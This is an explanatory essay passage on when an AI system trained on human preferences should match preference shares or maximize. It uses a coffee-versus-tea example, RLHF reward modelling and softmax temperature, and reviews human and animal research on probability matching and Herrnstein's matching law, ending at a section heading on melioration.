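# When an AI system should match human preference probabilities and when it should maximize

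## Preference probabilities, policies and what it means to match them

People often disagree about which of two answers is better. An AI system that answers the same question many times can give the more popular answer every time, which is called maximizing, or vary its answers so that each appears about as often as people prefer it, which is called matching. Psychologists and biologists studied both strategies in people and animals long before language models existed. In AI, the choice between them comes up mainly when language models are trained on human preferences. The usual method starts from data on how people's preferences split and can end with a model that gives only the majority's answer.

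*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "Please suggest a drink", with coffee and tea as two possible replies. Suppose 70% of people prefer the reply "coffee" and 30% prefer "tea". These percentages are preference shares, the fractions of a population that prefer each option.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each answer in a situation. With two drinks it comes down to one number, q, the probability of suggesting coffee, and tea gets the remaining 1 − q. A language model is a policy in this sense, since it assigns probabilities to possible replies and the user sees one draw. A reward function gives each answer a numerical score. The expected reward of a policy is the average score over its draws:

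expected reward = q × r(coffee) + (1 − q) × r(tea)

Suppose coffee scores 0.85 and tea 0, figures that the Bradley–Terry model below will justify. If q is the probability of choosing coffee, the expected reward is 0.85q. Maximizing means always choosing the option with the highest expected reward, so q = 1 and the expected reward is 0.85, the most any policy can achieve with these scores. Matching means choosing each option with probability equal to a target share, here q = 0.7, which gives an expected reward of about 0.6. A policy can also fall between the two. In an illustration by Xiao and colleagues, people split 70 to 30 between apples and oranges, and the model favours apples 90 to 10. To defend matching, one has to change the score or deny that a single fixed score captures what matters.

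### Four things that "70%" can mean

The 70% figure can refer to at least four different quantities, and an argument for matching one often fails for the others.

A preference share describes a split between people, such as 70 in a hundred who consistently prefer coffee and 30 who consistently prefer tea. A 70/30 policy gives the tea drinkers a 30% chance of the suggestion they want, while a maximizing policy gives them none. The case for matching here rests on how a system ought to treat a minority, not on average satisfaction, because the coffee drinkers now get tea suggested 30% of the time. A system that can find out who is asking does better than either policy by suggesting the drink each person prefers. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) proposes preserving the shares across a set of reward functions, each with a coherent viewpoint and its own policy. The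 fraction of reward functions that favour an answer should equal the fraction of annotators (the people who judge the model's outputs) who prefer it.

The same 70% can also describe one person who picks coffee on seven occasions in ten. Thurstone (1927), in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, built his theory of measurement on this kind of inconsistency. His Case I covers a single observer who judges the same pairs repeatedly. Case II extends the mathematics to a group in which each judge compares each pair once. Thurstone acknowledged that this extension was an assumption, and thought it safe unless the group was "split in some curious way" by prejudices about the thing judged, as a group of committed coffee drinkers and committed tea drinkers would be.

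Inconsistency of this kind is common in judgments of AI answers. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test in which ten people compared pairs of chatbot replies to their own queries, then repeated the comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 74% when the first verdict was "much better" and 59% when it was "slightly better". Someone who picks coffee with probability 0.7, independently each time, repeats their earlier choice with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. "Slightly better" verdicts were therefore about as stable as choices made with 70/30 probabilities, though this comparison is rough because there were only 29 such verdicts and the scale also allowed "about the same".

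Whether an AI system should match a person's choice frequencies depends on why the choices vary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) accepts that someone who chooses A over B in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A. It distinguishes this from choices that depend on the wording or order of the options, and from answers with no preference behind them. One annotator in its data scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Matching the frequencies of such answers reproduces noise. Random matching can also fail when the variation is meaningful. If someone chooses coffee in the morning and tea at night, with a 70/30 split overall, picking at random with those odds will often give them the wrong drink for the hour. A policy that takes the time of day into account would do better.

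On a third reading, the probability describes the system's own uncertainty. Suppose a user has one settled favourite drink, and the evidence so far makes it 70% likely to be coffee. That 70% is a credence, the probability an agent assigns to a hypothesis. It doesn't reflect disagreement between people or wavering by the user, and a single question to the user could settle the matter. *Collective Animal Behavior from Bayesian Estimation and Probability Matching* (2011), which models how animals in groups decide where to go, uses "probability matching" to mean that an individual chooses each option with the probability that it is the best one. Statisticians call this rule Thompson sampling. If the probabilities never change, it yields fewer right choices than always taking the likelier option. It can still be optimal when animals compete for resources, or when the estimates will change through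 learning. The argument from learning also applies to the drinks, since suggesting tea can reveal whether tea is the user's favourite.

Finally, 70% can be the frequency of an outcome in the world. Suppose a drinks machine with worn labels dispenses coffee on 70% of presses, and someone asks what the next press will bring. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *Express Your Doubts*, analyse the same situation with a biased coin that favours heads. A model that continues text should reproduce how often people write "heads", which may differ from how often the coin lands that way. A model meant to guess correctly should say "heads" every time. A user who wants the odds needs the number stated in the answer. Matching is hard to defend as a way of guessing here. Saldana, Claidière and colleagues (2022), in *Probability matching is not the default decision making strategy*, point out that with a 70–30 split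 of rewards, a matcher succeeds 58% of the time and a maximizer 70%.

Preference data often do not show which of these quantities lies behind a split. A split of about 70/30 between coffee and tea could come from a town where 70 of 100 people always choose coffee and 30 always choose tea, or from one where each person chooses coffee 70% of the time. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) calls the first source of randomness "preference heterogeneity" and the second "random preferences". Asking everyone a second time would distinguish the towns, because everyone in the first would repeat their answer but only about 58% in the second would. But Ghafouri and colleagues observe that the common preference datasets rarely include repeat judgments of the same output by the same person. The underlying preferences are even harder to recover in more varied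 populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices from differing annotators cannot identify the distribution of preferences, and that recovering it requires rankings of three or more answers.

### From preference shares to rewards and back

To train a model on choices, developers have to turn them into scores. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It ties the probability that people prefer one option to the difference between two rewards:

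P(coffee preferred to tea) = e^r(coffee) / (e^r(coffee) + e^r(tea)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(coffee) − r(tea)))

Rearranging shows that the logarithm of the odds equals the reward gap. With a 70/30 split, the odds of coffee are 7/3, so the gap is log(7/3), or about 0.85. The predicted choices depend only on this gap, so rewards of 0.85 and 0 predict the same choices as rewards of 10.85 and 10. For that reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a reward model as a proxy built from comparisons, not as an absolute measuring device.

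One derivation of the Bradley–Terry formula assumes that a person's liking for a drink on each occasion equals its reward plus a random error, and that the person takes the drink they like more at that moment. The formula follows if the errors have a Gumbel distribution, which is a bell-like curve. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a noise scale that can differ from prompt to prompt. Doubling the noise while the reward gap stays at 0.85 moves the split from 70/30 to about 60/40, and doubling the gap as well brings it back to 70/30. We can therefore infer only the size of the gap relative to the noise from people's choices, and a 70/30 split could come from a small gap with little noise or a large gap with more noise.

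That derivation describes one person whose choices vary, but developers fit the same formula to pooled data from many people. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) give each user a separate Bradley–Terry model with personal rewards. They describe the single reward function that standard training extracts from the pooled data as belonging to a "mythical" user. In the town of committed drinkers, nobody has a reward gap of 0.85. That number depends only on how many people prefer each drink, so it would be the same whether the tea drinkers mildly preferred tea or could not stand coffee.

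The softmax policy runs the calculation in the other direction, from rewards to probabilities. It gives each answer y a probability proportional to the exponential of its reward, divided by a temperature T:

π(y) = e^(r(y)/T) / Σ e^(r(y′)/T)

The sum runs over all possible answers. At T = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, so a gap of log(7/3) produces coffee 70% of the time and tea 30%, matching the preference shares. Lowering T to 0.5 squares the odds and raises coffee to 84%, and at T = 0.1 coffee exceeds 99.9%. Softmax approaches maximizing as T approaches zero, and a 50/50 split between the two drinks as T grows. Xiao and colleagues define a "preference matching" policy as softmax at temperature 1 and ask for it only on prompts that have no single correct answer.

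With more than two options, softmax can stop matching people's shares. Suppose tea is split into green and black. Coffee drinkers still put coffee first and have no preference between the teas, while tea drinkers divide evenly between them. Each tea loses to coffee 30 to 70, and the teas tie with each other. Rewards of 0.85 for coffee and 0 for each tea fit all these comparisons. Yet softmax at temperature 1 suggests coffee only 7/13 of the time, about 54%, though it is still the first choice of 70% of people. When a menu contains near-duplicates, matching the pairwise shares is a different target from matching the first-choice shares.

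### How preference training uses both rules

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model against a reward learned from people's comparisons. Developers begin with a model already trained on text and on examples of good answers.

1. **Comparisons.** The model produces pairs of replies to a prompt, and annotators mark the one they prefer. Out of 1,000 judgments on the drinks prompt, about 700 would favour coffee. Splits like this are ordinary: Xiao and colleagues cite disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two RLHF projects with trained labelers.
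2. **Reward model.** A second model learns to score replies so that the Bradley–Terry formula predicts the annotators' choices as well as possible. In statistical terms this is logistic regression on reward differences. For the drinks, the best fit is the gap at which the predicted probability of coffee equals the observed 70%, which is log(7/3) once more.
3. **Policy training.** Developers then adjust the language model to raise its expected reward.

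The second step is a form of matching and the third a form of maximizing. A well-fitted reward model contains the 70/30 split, but a policy trained only to maximize expected reward loses it and always says "coffee". This happens however small the majority is. In an example from Xiao and colleagues, a 51/49 split leaves a reward gap of only 0.04, but maximizing reward alone still produces the majority's answer every time. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which keeps the policy from always giving the majority's answer.

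### Probability matching and the matching law

The older research on people and animals uses "matching" for two different regularities. In probability matching, choices follow the probabilities of outcomes: a person who sees a light appear on the left 70% of the time guesses "left" on about 70% of trials. The matching law, which the psychologist Richard Herrnstein proposed in 1961 after experiments with pigeons, relates choices to the rewards that an animal has actually collected:

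choices of A / all choices = rewards obtained from A / all rewards obtained

Probability matching and the matching law are easy to confuse because of their names. *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition* (2015) introduces them side by side as closely related phenomena, while Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, warn against mixing them up. Suppose a left lever gives a reward on 70% of presses and a right lever on 30%, whatever the animal did before. An animal that matches probabilities presses left 70 times in a hundred and gets about 49 rewards there, plus about 9 from its 30 presses on the right. The left lever then receives 70% of the presses but supplies 84% of the rewards, and the matching law requires those shares to be equal. An animal that presses only the left lever obeys the law, since that lever receives all its presses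 and supplies all its rewards, and it also maximizes its reward.

*Matching Behavior as a Tradeoff* explains that experimenters observe the matching law most consistently with schedules in which a reward becomes available after some interval and stays available until the animal collects it. Payoffs on these schedules depend on earlier choices. It makes sense to visit the poorer option occasionally, because after a long enough absence a reward is sure to be available there.

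A system that suggests coffee 70% of the time because 70% of people prefer it is probability matching, using preference shares in place of outcome frequencies. Herrnstein's pigeon experiments are evidence about this policy only if the value of suggesting tea depends on how long ago the system last suggested it.

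## Why matching loses when one fixed score counts

In the drinks example, always suggesting coffee earned an expected reward of 0.85, and matching earned about 0.6. Maximizing does at least as well as matching for any set of options with fixed scores. Suppose a policy chooses option i with probability qᵢ, and option i has an expected reward of rᵢ. The policy's expected reward is then a weighted average of the options' rewards, with weights that add up to 1:

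q₁r₁ + q₂r₂ + … + qₙrₙ ≤ (q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ) × r(best) = r(best)

When a policy mixes options, its expected score is a weighted average of their scores, so it cannot exceed the highest of them. A policy that always chooses the best option gets that highest score. A mixture can tie with it only if every option the mixture uses is tied for best.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, gives a more general version. He imagines an agent who can freely toss a coin of any bias, and asks when the coin would help. In one example, a driver at an empty crossing wants to skip the stop sign but fears that a patrol officer is watching. Once the driver assigns a probability to the officer being there, stopping and skipping each have an expected value, and tossing a coin only averages the two. So uncertainty about the world is not by itself a reason to randomize.

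The loss from matching has a simple formula when a right guess scores 1 and a wrong guess scores 0. Suppose one of two outcomes occurs with probability p, which is at least a half. A maximizer always guesses that outcome and succeeds with probability p. A matcher guesses it with probability p and the other outcome with probability 1 − p, and so succeeds with probability p² + (1 − p)². The difference is

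p − [p² + (1 − p)²] = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

Matching's expected loss relative to maximizing is how often the matcher guesses the less likely outcome, multiplied by how much each of those guesses lowers its chance of being right. At p = 0.7, the loss is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, the gap between 58% accuracy for matching and 70% for maximizing.

| Share of the likelier outcome | Maximizing succeeds | Matching succeeds | Loss in points |
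|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 50.0% | 1.0 |
| 60% | 60% | 52.0% | 8.0 |
| 70% | 70% | 58.0% | 12.0 |
| 75% | 75% | 62.5% | 12.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 82.0% | 8.0 |
| 99% | 99% | 98.0% | 1.0 |

With two outcomes, the loss from matching never exceeds 12.5 percentage points. It is small near 50/50 because both guesses are about equally good, and small when one outcome is nearly certain because the matcher rarely guesses the other. The loss can be larger with more outcomes. If three outcomes have probabilities of 70%, 15% and 15%, a matcher succeeds 53.5% of the time and a maximizer 70%.

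The same arithmetic applies to 100 users, 70 of whom want coffee and 30 of whom want tea, if a suggestion scores 1 when it fits the user. Always suggesting coffee satisfies 70 people. Matching satisfies 58 on average (49 of the coffee drinkers and 9 of the tea drinkers). That is 12 fewer people, but each tea drinker has a 30% chance of getting a suggestion that fits.

Giving the tea drinkers more weight does not make matching the better policy. Suppose a right suggestion is worth 1 to a coffee drinker and w to a tea drinker. Always suggesting coffee then scores 70 and always suggesting tea scores 30w, so coffee is better when w is below 7/3 and tea is better when w is above it. A 70/30 mixture never scores higher than both. Someone who wants the mixture has to object to adding up satisfaction in this way, for example because it is unfair to leave a minority with no chance of a right suggestion.

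### People often match anyway

Psychologists have studied this choice since the early 1950s. In the standard task, a participant guesses which of two lights will come on, sees the answer, and repeats this for hundreds of trials. One light comes on in about 70% of trials, independently of earlier trials. Koehler and James (2014), in *Probability Matching, Fast and Slow*, review the results and describe a typical split between participants who match and those who maximize. Matching persists even when the experimenters state the odds at the start, so ignorance of the odds cannot fully explain it.

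Koehler and James had earlier tested whether people would defend matching on reflection, in *Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009). They told 120 students that 40 random draws from a bag of red and green marbles had produced 30 greens and 10 reds. The students then guessed the colours of 20 more draws, at $0.50 for each correct guess. At these odds, always guessing green earns $7.50 on average and matching earns $6.25. Among the 102 students in the analysis, 46 exactly matched their own estimate of the odds and only 14 always guessed green.

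The students then ranked several strategies by how much each would earn. Of the 46 strict matchers, 18 ranked maximizing above matching, while only one of the 14 maximizers ranked matching higher. Many people who match will therefore call it the worse strategy once they see the alternative, but far from all will. Across the whole group, 50 students favoured maximizing and 52 favoured matching.

Koehler and James think maximizing often doesn't occur to people. In another of their experiments, participants looked for dollar coins under ten pairs of cups. For each pair, a roll of a die with seven green faces and three red ones had decided whether the coin went under the green cup or the red one. Some participants were first asked which would earn more, ten green guesses or seven green and three red. They were more likely to maximize than participants who weren't asked.

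In the first cups study, participants also took the cognitive reflection test, three mathematical problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. People with higher scores tended to guess the likelier colour more often (r = 0.40), and the relationship remained after the researchers controlled for mathematical ability. People who got all three right came close to maximizing on average, and people who got none right came close to matching.

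Koehler and James prefer an explanation called "expectation matching". Someone who hears about the die immediately expects seven greens and three reds in ten rolls. That is a correct estimate of how many greens will appear, but the person then also uses it to decide how many greens to guess. If this explanation is right, people should match less when nothing prompts them to think about the whole series. In one test, participants either played the same 70/30 game ten times or played ten different games with the same odds, such as a wheel of fortune and a bingo cage. With the repeated game, 38% matched strictly and 44% maximized, compared with 3% and 70% with the ten different games. The odds were the same in both conditions, so a rational response to them cannot explain the difference.

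Practice and incentives reduce matching. In *A Re-Examination of Probability Matching and Rational Choice*, Shanks, Tunney and McCarthy (2002) report that large payments, regular feedback and long training all increased maximizing. After every 50 trials, participants saw their own success rate beside that of an optimal strategy. According to the 2014 review, 6 of 16 participants maximized for at least 50 trials in a row in an experiment of 300 trials, and 8 of 12 did so in an experiment of 1,800. These samples are too small to give a reliable rate of maximizing. Shanks and colleagues interpret their results as support for rational choice theory. Koehler and James are more struck by how long people took to find such a simple strategy despite repeated feedback that they could do better.

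Newer experiments show that how often people maximize depends on the task. Saldana and colleagues paid people to pick the shape that would bring a reward, over 240 trials. The best shape paid off 70% of the time, and the remaining rewards went to one other shape in one version of the task and two others in another. By the last block of trials, 5 of 20 people were maximizing with two shapes and 12 of 20 with three. The gap remained with twice as many trials, when 13 of 39 people maximized with two shapes and 26 of 39 with three.

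The researchers also trained Guinea baboons to do a touch-screen version of the task for food, and all of them ended up maximizing with two shapes and with three. In a variant, a baboon that chose the wrong shape could then select the right one and still get the food, so a mistake only meant an extra tap. Only 2 of 13 baboons maximized in this variant, and most kept touching the same part of the screen. Human choices hardly changed under the same variant. The baboons seem to have maximized only when it brought them more food.

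### Patterns and changing odds

The best-known defence of matching is that people are looking for patterns. The lights in the experiment are random, but few sequences in ordinary life are, and someone who found the pattern in a 70/30 sequence would guess the more common light 70% of the time and be right every time. Gaissmaier and Schooler tested this idea in 2008. They used the random first half of a task to sort participants into matchers and maximizers, then introduced a pattern in the second half, which the matchers were more likely to find and exploit. Other researchers added alternations to a random sequence to make it look more random, and this led people to maximize more. Saldana and colleagues also favour this explanation, arguing that looking for patterns is harder with three shapes than with two, so people give up sooner and maximize.

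The 2009 marble experiment counts against the idea that people match because they are looking for patterns. Half the students saw the 40 draws one at a time, and the other half heard only the totals. Half made their 20 guesses in order, and the other half said only how many times they would guess each colour. Students who heard totals and gave totals could neither see a pattern nor use one, yet Koehler and James found no less matching in that condition. In a repeat of the study with hypothetical payments, strict matching was most common in that condition.

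Koehler and James also point out in their review that people don't need to match in order to look for patterns. Participants see which light came on regardless of their guess, so guessing the less likely light gives them no extra information. They could guess the likelier light every time, watch for patterns, and change their guesses if they found one.

Feher da Silva, Victorino and colleagues (2017), in *Exploration and recency as the main proximate causes of probability matching*, tried to measure how much searching for patterns lowers people's success rate. They gave 84 young adults 300 trials in which a ball appeared on one side of the screen 70% of the time. In the last 100 trials, participants chose that side 77% of the time on average, for an expected success rate of about 61%. The researchers then fitted a learning model that estimates each option's value separately for each recent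 sequence of outcomes and chooses between the options with a softmax rule.

An estimated 85% of participants were searching for patterns, mostly on the assumption that each outcome depended on the previous one or two. But the search had an estimated impact on performance of only 6%, compared with 13% for recency (giving too much weight to the latest outcomes) and 19% for exploration. "Exploration" in this model is the amount of randomness in the softmax rule, so the 19% measures how much random choice lowered performance. It does not establish that participants were choosing at random in order to learn.

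Even finding a pattern would not justify matching at random. For the user who wants coffee in the morning and tea at night, a policy that uses the time of day is maximizing, because it chooses the best drink at each hour.

The argument from changing environments has the same problem. Suppose that green has a 90% chance of appearing during three quarters of a long experiment and a 10% chance during the rest, in long stretches that switch without warning. Green then appears 70% of the time overall. Always guessing green succeeds 70% of the time, and guessing green at random on 70% of trials succeeds 58% of the time. A player who repeats the last outcome succeeds about 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), if we ignore the few trials just after a switch. This player guesses green about 70% of the time and would look like a matcher to anyone who counted only the totals, but does better because the guesses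 follow the changes.

If the odds never change, the same habit of repeating the last outcome is right 58% of the time, exactly as often as matching. People might therefore be carrying a sensible habit into an experiment where it doesn't help. The data of Feher da Silva and colleagues offer only weak support for this. In the last 100 trials, 65% of guesses repeated the previous outcome, but guesses that ignored the previous outcome would have agreed with it about 61% of the time.

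### Uncertain beliefs and limited computation

Some psychologists see a kind of rationality in matching because of its role in studies of reasoning. Bayesian models of thought assume that people hold a credence in each hypothesis and update it by Bayes's theorem as evidence comes in. Researchers often test such a model by comparing the updated credences, called the posterior, with the share of participants who choose each hypothesis, and they count a close match as support.

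Eberhardt and Danks (2011), in *Confirmation in the Cognitive Sciences*, object that this gets the prediction wrong. Suppose the model gives three hypotheses posteriors of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, and participants only want to be right. If they are rational Bayesians with the same evidence and the same starting beliefs, they should all choose the third hypothesis, so a 30/30/40 spread of answers conflicts with the prediction. A person who matches the posteriors is right 34% of the time, against 40% for always choosing the third. The usual arguments for Bayesian updating support choosing the option with the highest expected utility, not drawing an answer at random from the posterior. It would also be odd, they add, for people to manage the hard task of calculating the posterior and then fail at the easy one of picking its largest value.

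Eberhardt and Danks also note that a group can match even when none of its members do. Participants in these studies often answer only once, and small differences between their beliefs or values could produce a spread of answers even if everyone maximizes. Repeated answers from the same people are needed to tell whether individuals match or maximize.

Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, reply that choosing at random can be sensible when thinking takes time. They suppose that a person cannot calculate the posterior exactly but can draw samples from it, each a possible state of the world. The person draws k samples and takes the action that most of them favour. With k = 1, this is matching. If the better of two actions is right with probability 0.7, the person succeeds 58% of the time with one sample, about 61% with three, and about 63% with five. The rate approaches 70%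 as k grows.

Most of the benefit comes from the first imagined case. Averaged over easy and hard decisions, with p equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.5 and 1, the success rate is 50% for a blind guess, 67% with one imagined case, 70% with three and 75% with the full posterior. Suppose that acting takes five seconds, each imagined case takes one more, and the person gains $1 for a right decision and loses $1 for a wrong one. The person earns about $3.33 a minute by deciding from one case and $3.00 by deciding from three, because imagining more cases leaves time for fewer decisions. Under these payoffs, Vul and colleagues find that a single case is best whenever acting takes less than about ten times as long as imagining one.

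This is a good argument for stopping early when imagining each case takes a lot of effort, but it does not cover someone who already knows the odds. The participants in the cups experiment knew that the die had seven green faces, and always choosing green would have taken them less effort than keeping count of a 7-to-3 split. The argument also does not cover a developer who has already collected 1,000 judgments, found that 70% favour coffee, and can act on the majority with no further effort.

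Limited memory is a stronger reason to randomize. Icard describes an agent who watches a coin and must keep guessing whether it lands heads 99% or 90% of the time. The agent can remember only its current guess. Its best fixed rule is to start with "99%" and switch permanently to "90%" at the first tail. Even a 99% coin lands tails eventually, so this rule is right about 68% of the time after 100 tosses, 57% after 200, and hardly more often than chance after 500. If the agent instead switches back with a probability of about 3% each time it sees a head, it is right at least 77% of the time at any point after the first few dozen tosses. No fixed rule with so little memory can do this, even if the agent picks the rule at random at the start.

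The exception is real, but it does not support matching in particular, because the 3% is the calculated best switching rate for these two coins, not the agent's credence in either hypothesis.

Arumugam et al. (2024) treat limited capacity differently, defining the best way of choosing as the one that best balances expected reward against the amount of information about the world that the choice has to carry. A random policy can win under that rule because the score penalizes precision, unlike the score in the proof. Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, surveys attempts to justify acting at random and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences.

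### What the proof assumes

The proof assumes that the score is known and correct. If a system believes that 70% of people want coffee when in fact 70% want tea, always suggesting coffee satisfies 30% of them and matching satisfies 42%. But matching does better on average only if the system is more likely to have the majority backwards than right, and such a system would do better still by always suggesting tea. An agent that is merely unsure of the score can average over the possibilities and maximize the result, as long as it learns nothing from its choices, because the score for a single suggestion leaves out the value of anything learned from it.

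The payoffs must also not depend on whether the agent randomizes. Icard gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent who learns a player's policy before choosing a move. A predictable player loses to this opponent, so it is better to choose each move at random with equal probability.

Competition can make matching a stable policy. In an example from Eberhardt and Danks, food is at place X with probability 0.75 and at place Y with probability 0.25, and two foragers who go to the same place get nothing. If one goes to X 75% of the time, the other expects the same amount at X (0.75 × 0.25) as at Y (0.25 × 0.75), so neither gains by changing policy when both match. The result fails if foragers who meet can share the food. Such competition is usually absent when an AI system gives two users the same suggestion, such as "coffee".

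The proof also assumes that payoffs from separate choices add up. Icard uses the stop sign example again to show what happens when they do not. A driver will meet 35 signs, each with a 10% chance of an officer, and the fine for being caught skipping one is 20. Stopping K times costs 1.1^K in total wear on the car, so each stop adds more than the one before. Stopping at every sign costs 28.1. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, at an expected cost of 27.1. This plan mixes the two actions but needs no randomness, since the driver can pick the three signs in advance. A driver who cannot remember earlier signs cannot carry it out. For that driver, skipping each sign with probability 0.1 has an expected cost of 27.4, which is still better than always stopping. The 10% skipping rate approximates three signs in 35 and matches the 10% chance of an officer only by coincidence.

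A request for ten drink ideas has the same feature, because a tenth "coffee" on the list adds nothing to the first. A system that writes the whole list can vary it deliberately. But a language model that answers ten people in separate conversations, with no record of its other answers, can vary them only by randomizing. In evolutionary explanations of matching, payoffs also don't add up, because growth multiplies across generations.

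Finally, the reward for each option must not depend on the agent's earlier choices. The proof uses one fixed ranking of the options, and always picking the top one is best only while that ranking holds. The ranking can change if food builds up at a lever while an animal ignores it, or if a user who has heard "coffee" every morning this week would now prefer tea.

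## The matching law and payoffs that shrink with use

Herrnstein's *Relative and Absolute Strength of Response as a Function of Frequency* (1961) reported the experiment behind the matching law, in which three hungry pigeons could peck a red key or a white one for grain. Each key had its own variable-interval schedule, on which rewards arrive after random delays and wait to be collected. The chance that food was waiting at a key therefore grew while a pigeon neglected it.

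Herrnstein varied the average delay on each key while keeping the combined supply at one reward every 1.5 minutes. With average delays of 2.25 and 4.5 minutes, for example, the faster key supplied two-thirds of the rewards. Each key's share of pecks stayed within about 8% of its share of rewards. The birds pecked so often that they collected nearly everything the schedules offered, however they divided their pecks, so the shares did not match just because more pecking brings more food.

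The result depended on a penalty for switching. For 1.5 seconds after a bird changed keys, no peck could bring a reward. When Herrnstein removed this delay, two pigeons gave 50% and 56% of their pecks to a key that supplied about 66% of the rewards. He suggested that without the delay, a switch sometimes brought food at once, which trained the birds to switch more.

Herrnstein did not think the birds were comparing the keys. If a bird pecks each key at a rate proportional to the rewards from that key alone, the constant of proportionality cancels out, and each key's share of the pecks equals its share of the rewards.

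Later experiments often found departures from the law, and in 1974 the psychologist William Baum proposed a more flexible version:

log(B₁/B₂) = a × log(R₁/R₂) + log b

B₁ and B₂ are the responses to each option, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards obtained from them. The number a measures sensitivity to the rewards, and b measures bias towards one option for other reasons, such as its colour. Herrnstein's law is the case where a and b both equal 1. *Within-Session Matching Analyses to Quantify the Effects of Individualized Preferred Interactions* (2026) gives a typical sensitivity of about 0.8 in animal experiments. With that sensitivity and no bias, an animal that gets 80% of its rewards from one option chooses that option about 75% of the time.

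### When the law gives the best mix

Suppose that an empty lever refills with probability λ at each step and holds one reward at most. An animal visits it with probability π at each step, regardless of what it did before. If k steps have passed since the last visit, the lever is full with probability 1 − (1 − λ)^k. Averaging over the random gaps between visits gives

pay per visit = λ / (λ + π(1 − λ))

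A lever that the animal visits at every step pays λ per visit, and one that it hardly ever visits pays almost 1. Multiplying the pay per visit by π gives the lever's reward per step. The derivative of that product is the gain from visiting slightly more often:

d/dπ [πλ / (λ + π(1 − λ))] = [λ / (λ + π(1 − λ))]² = (pay per visit)²

An animal that chooses one of two levers at each step can visit one more often only by visiting the other less. Its total reward peaks when an extra visit would add the same amount at either lever, since otherwise it could gain by shifting some visits. That amount is the square of the lever's reward per visit, so at the peak both levers must give the same reward per visit. Each lever's share of the rewards then equals its share of the visits, which is the matching law. Guo and Hermundstad (2025), in *Environmental dynamics impact whether matching is optimal*, derive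 the same squared relationship for visits in continuous time.

The table shows the result when the left lever refills with probability 0.3 and the right lever with probability 0.1.

| Visits to left lever | Left pay per visit | Right pay per visit | Total reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.322 |
| 70% | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.347 |
| 79% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.351 |
| 90% | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.343 |
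| 100% | 0.30 | – | 0.300 |

An animal earns the most, about 0.35 per step, by choosing the left lever 79% of the time, compared with 0.30 for always choosing left. Choosing left 70% or 90% of the time reduces the best total by less than 3%.

The gain comes from visiting both levers, and choosing between them at random reduces it. An animal that can count could earn 0.364 per step by repeating a cycle of four visits to the left lever followed by one to the right. This cycle breaks the matching law slightly, because the left lever gets 80% of the visits and supplies about 77% of the rewards. Matching is therefore optimal only among policies that choose levers at random with fixed probabilities. *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, which studies monkeys choosing between coloured targets that refill in this way, includes the same restriction when it describes matching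 as optimal under steady refill rates.

### When obeying the law costs rewards

With fixed payoff probabilities, always choosing the best lever obeys the law, but so does always choosing the worst one.

Even among options that refill, following the law may not give the best mix of visits. Guo and Hermundstad compare a shop shelf that a worker restocks once it is empty, a pail that fills whenever it rains, and a beehive where every visit scares off the bees, even if there was no honey to collect. If all the options work like the shelf, the best fixed visiting rates follow the law. This is also true if they all work like the pail, or all like the beehive, as long as their refill times follow the same kind of distribution. If some work like the pail and others like the beehive, the best rates generally don't follow the law. Following it tends to lose more reward when refills are slow.

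Prelec (1982), in *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function*, gives a simpler case where the law does badly. A steady option pays with probability 0.03 every time, as on what psychologists call a variable-ratio schedule. A refilling option gains a reward with probability 0.02 per trial and holds it until someone chooses that option. Three rules give three different results:

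- **Maximizing over the long run** means choosing the steady option twelve times, then the refilling option once. This earns 4.55 rewards per 100 trials.
- **Taking whichever option is likelier to pay on the next trial** leads to strict alternation, which earns 3.48.
- **Obeying the matching law** earns 3.00.

The last figure is what someone would earn by never choosing the refilling option, because the law requires both options to yield the same reward per choice, and the steady one always yields 0.03. When the law holds, an extra choice of the steady option adds 0.03 rewards, while an extra choice of the refilling option adds only 0.03², or 0.0009. Someone who chooses at random earns the most, about 4.4 rewards per 100 trials, by taking the refilling option about 10% of the time, whereas the law requires taking it about 66% of the time.

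Herrnstein and Heyman tested pigeons on mixed schedules of this kind in 1979. According to *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules*, earlier work had found that pigeons followed the matching law and preferred the interval schedule, although they would have had to prefer the ratio schedule to get the most food. Prelec concludes from the wider evidence that animals respond to the average return from each option, not to what one more response would add.

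Green, Rachlin and Hanson, in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, object that these experiments ignored the value of leisure. Food on an interval schedule becomes available while the bird rests, but on a ratio schedule the bird must peck to make food available. A bird that values rest as well as food might be better off favouring the interval schedule. This objection weakens the claim that the pigeons chose badly, but a bird that follows the matching law still collects less food than it could.

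Another objection is that the schedules might produce the law by themselves. *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* reports computer simulations in which the law held regardless of the preference the researchers specified. This cannot be true of every mixed schedule, because in Prelec's example, someone who takes the refilling option at random on 10% of trials gets about 39% of their rewards from it.

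### Melioration

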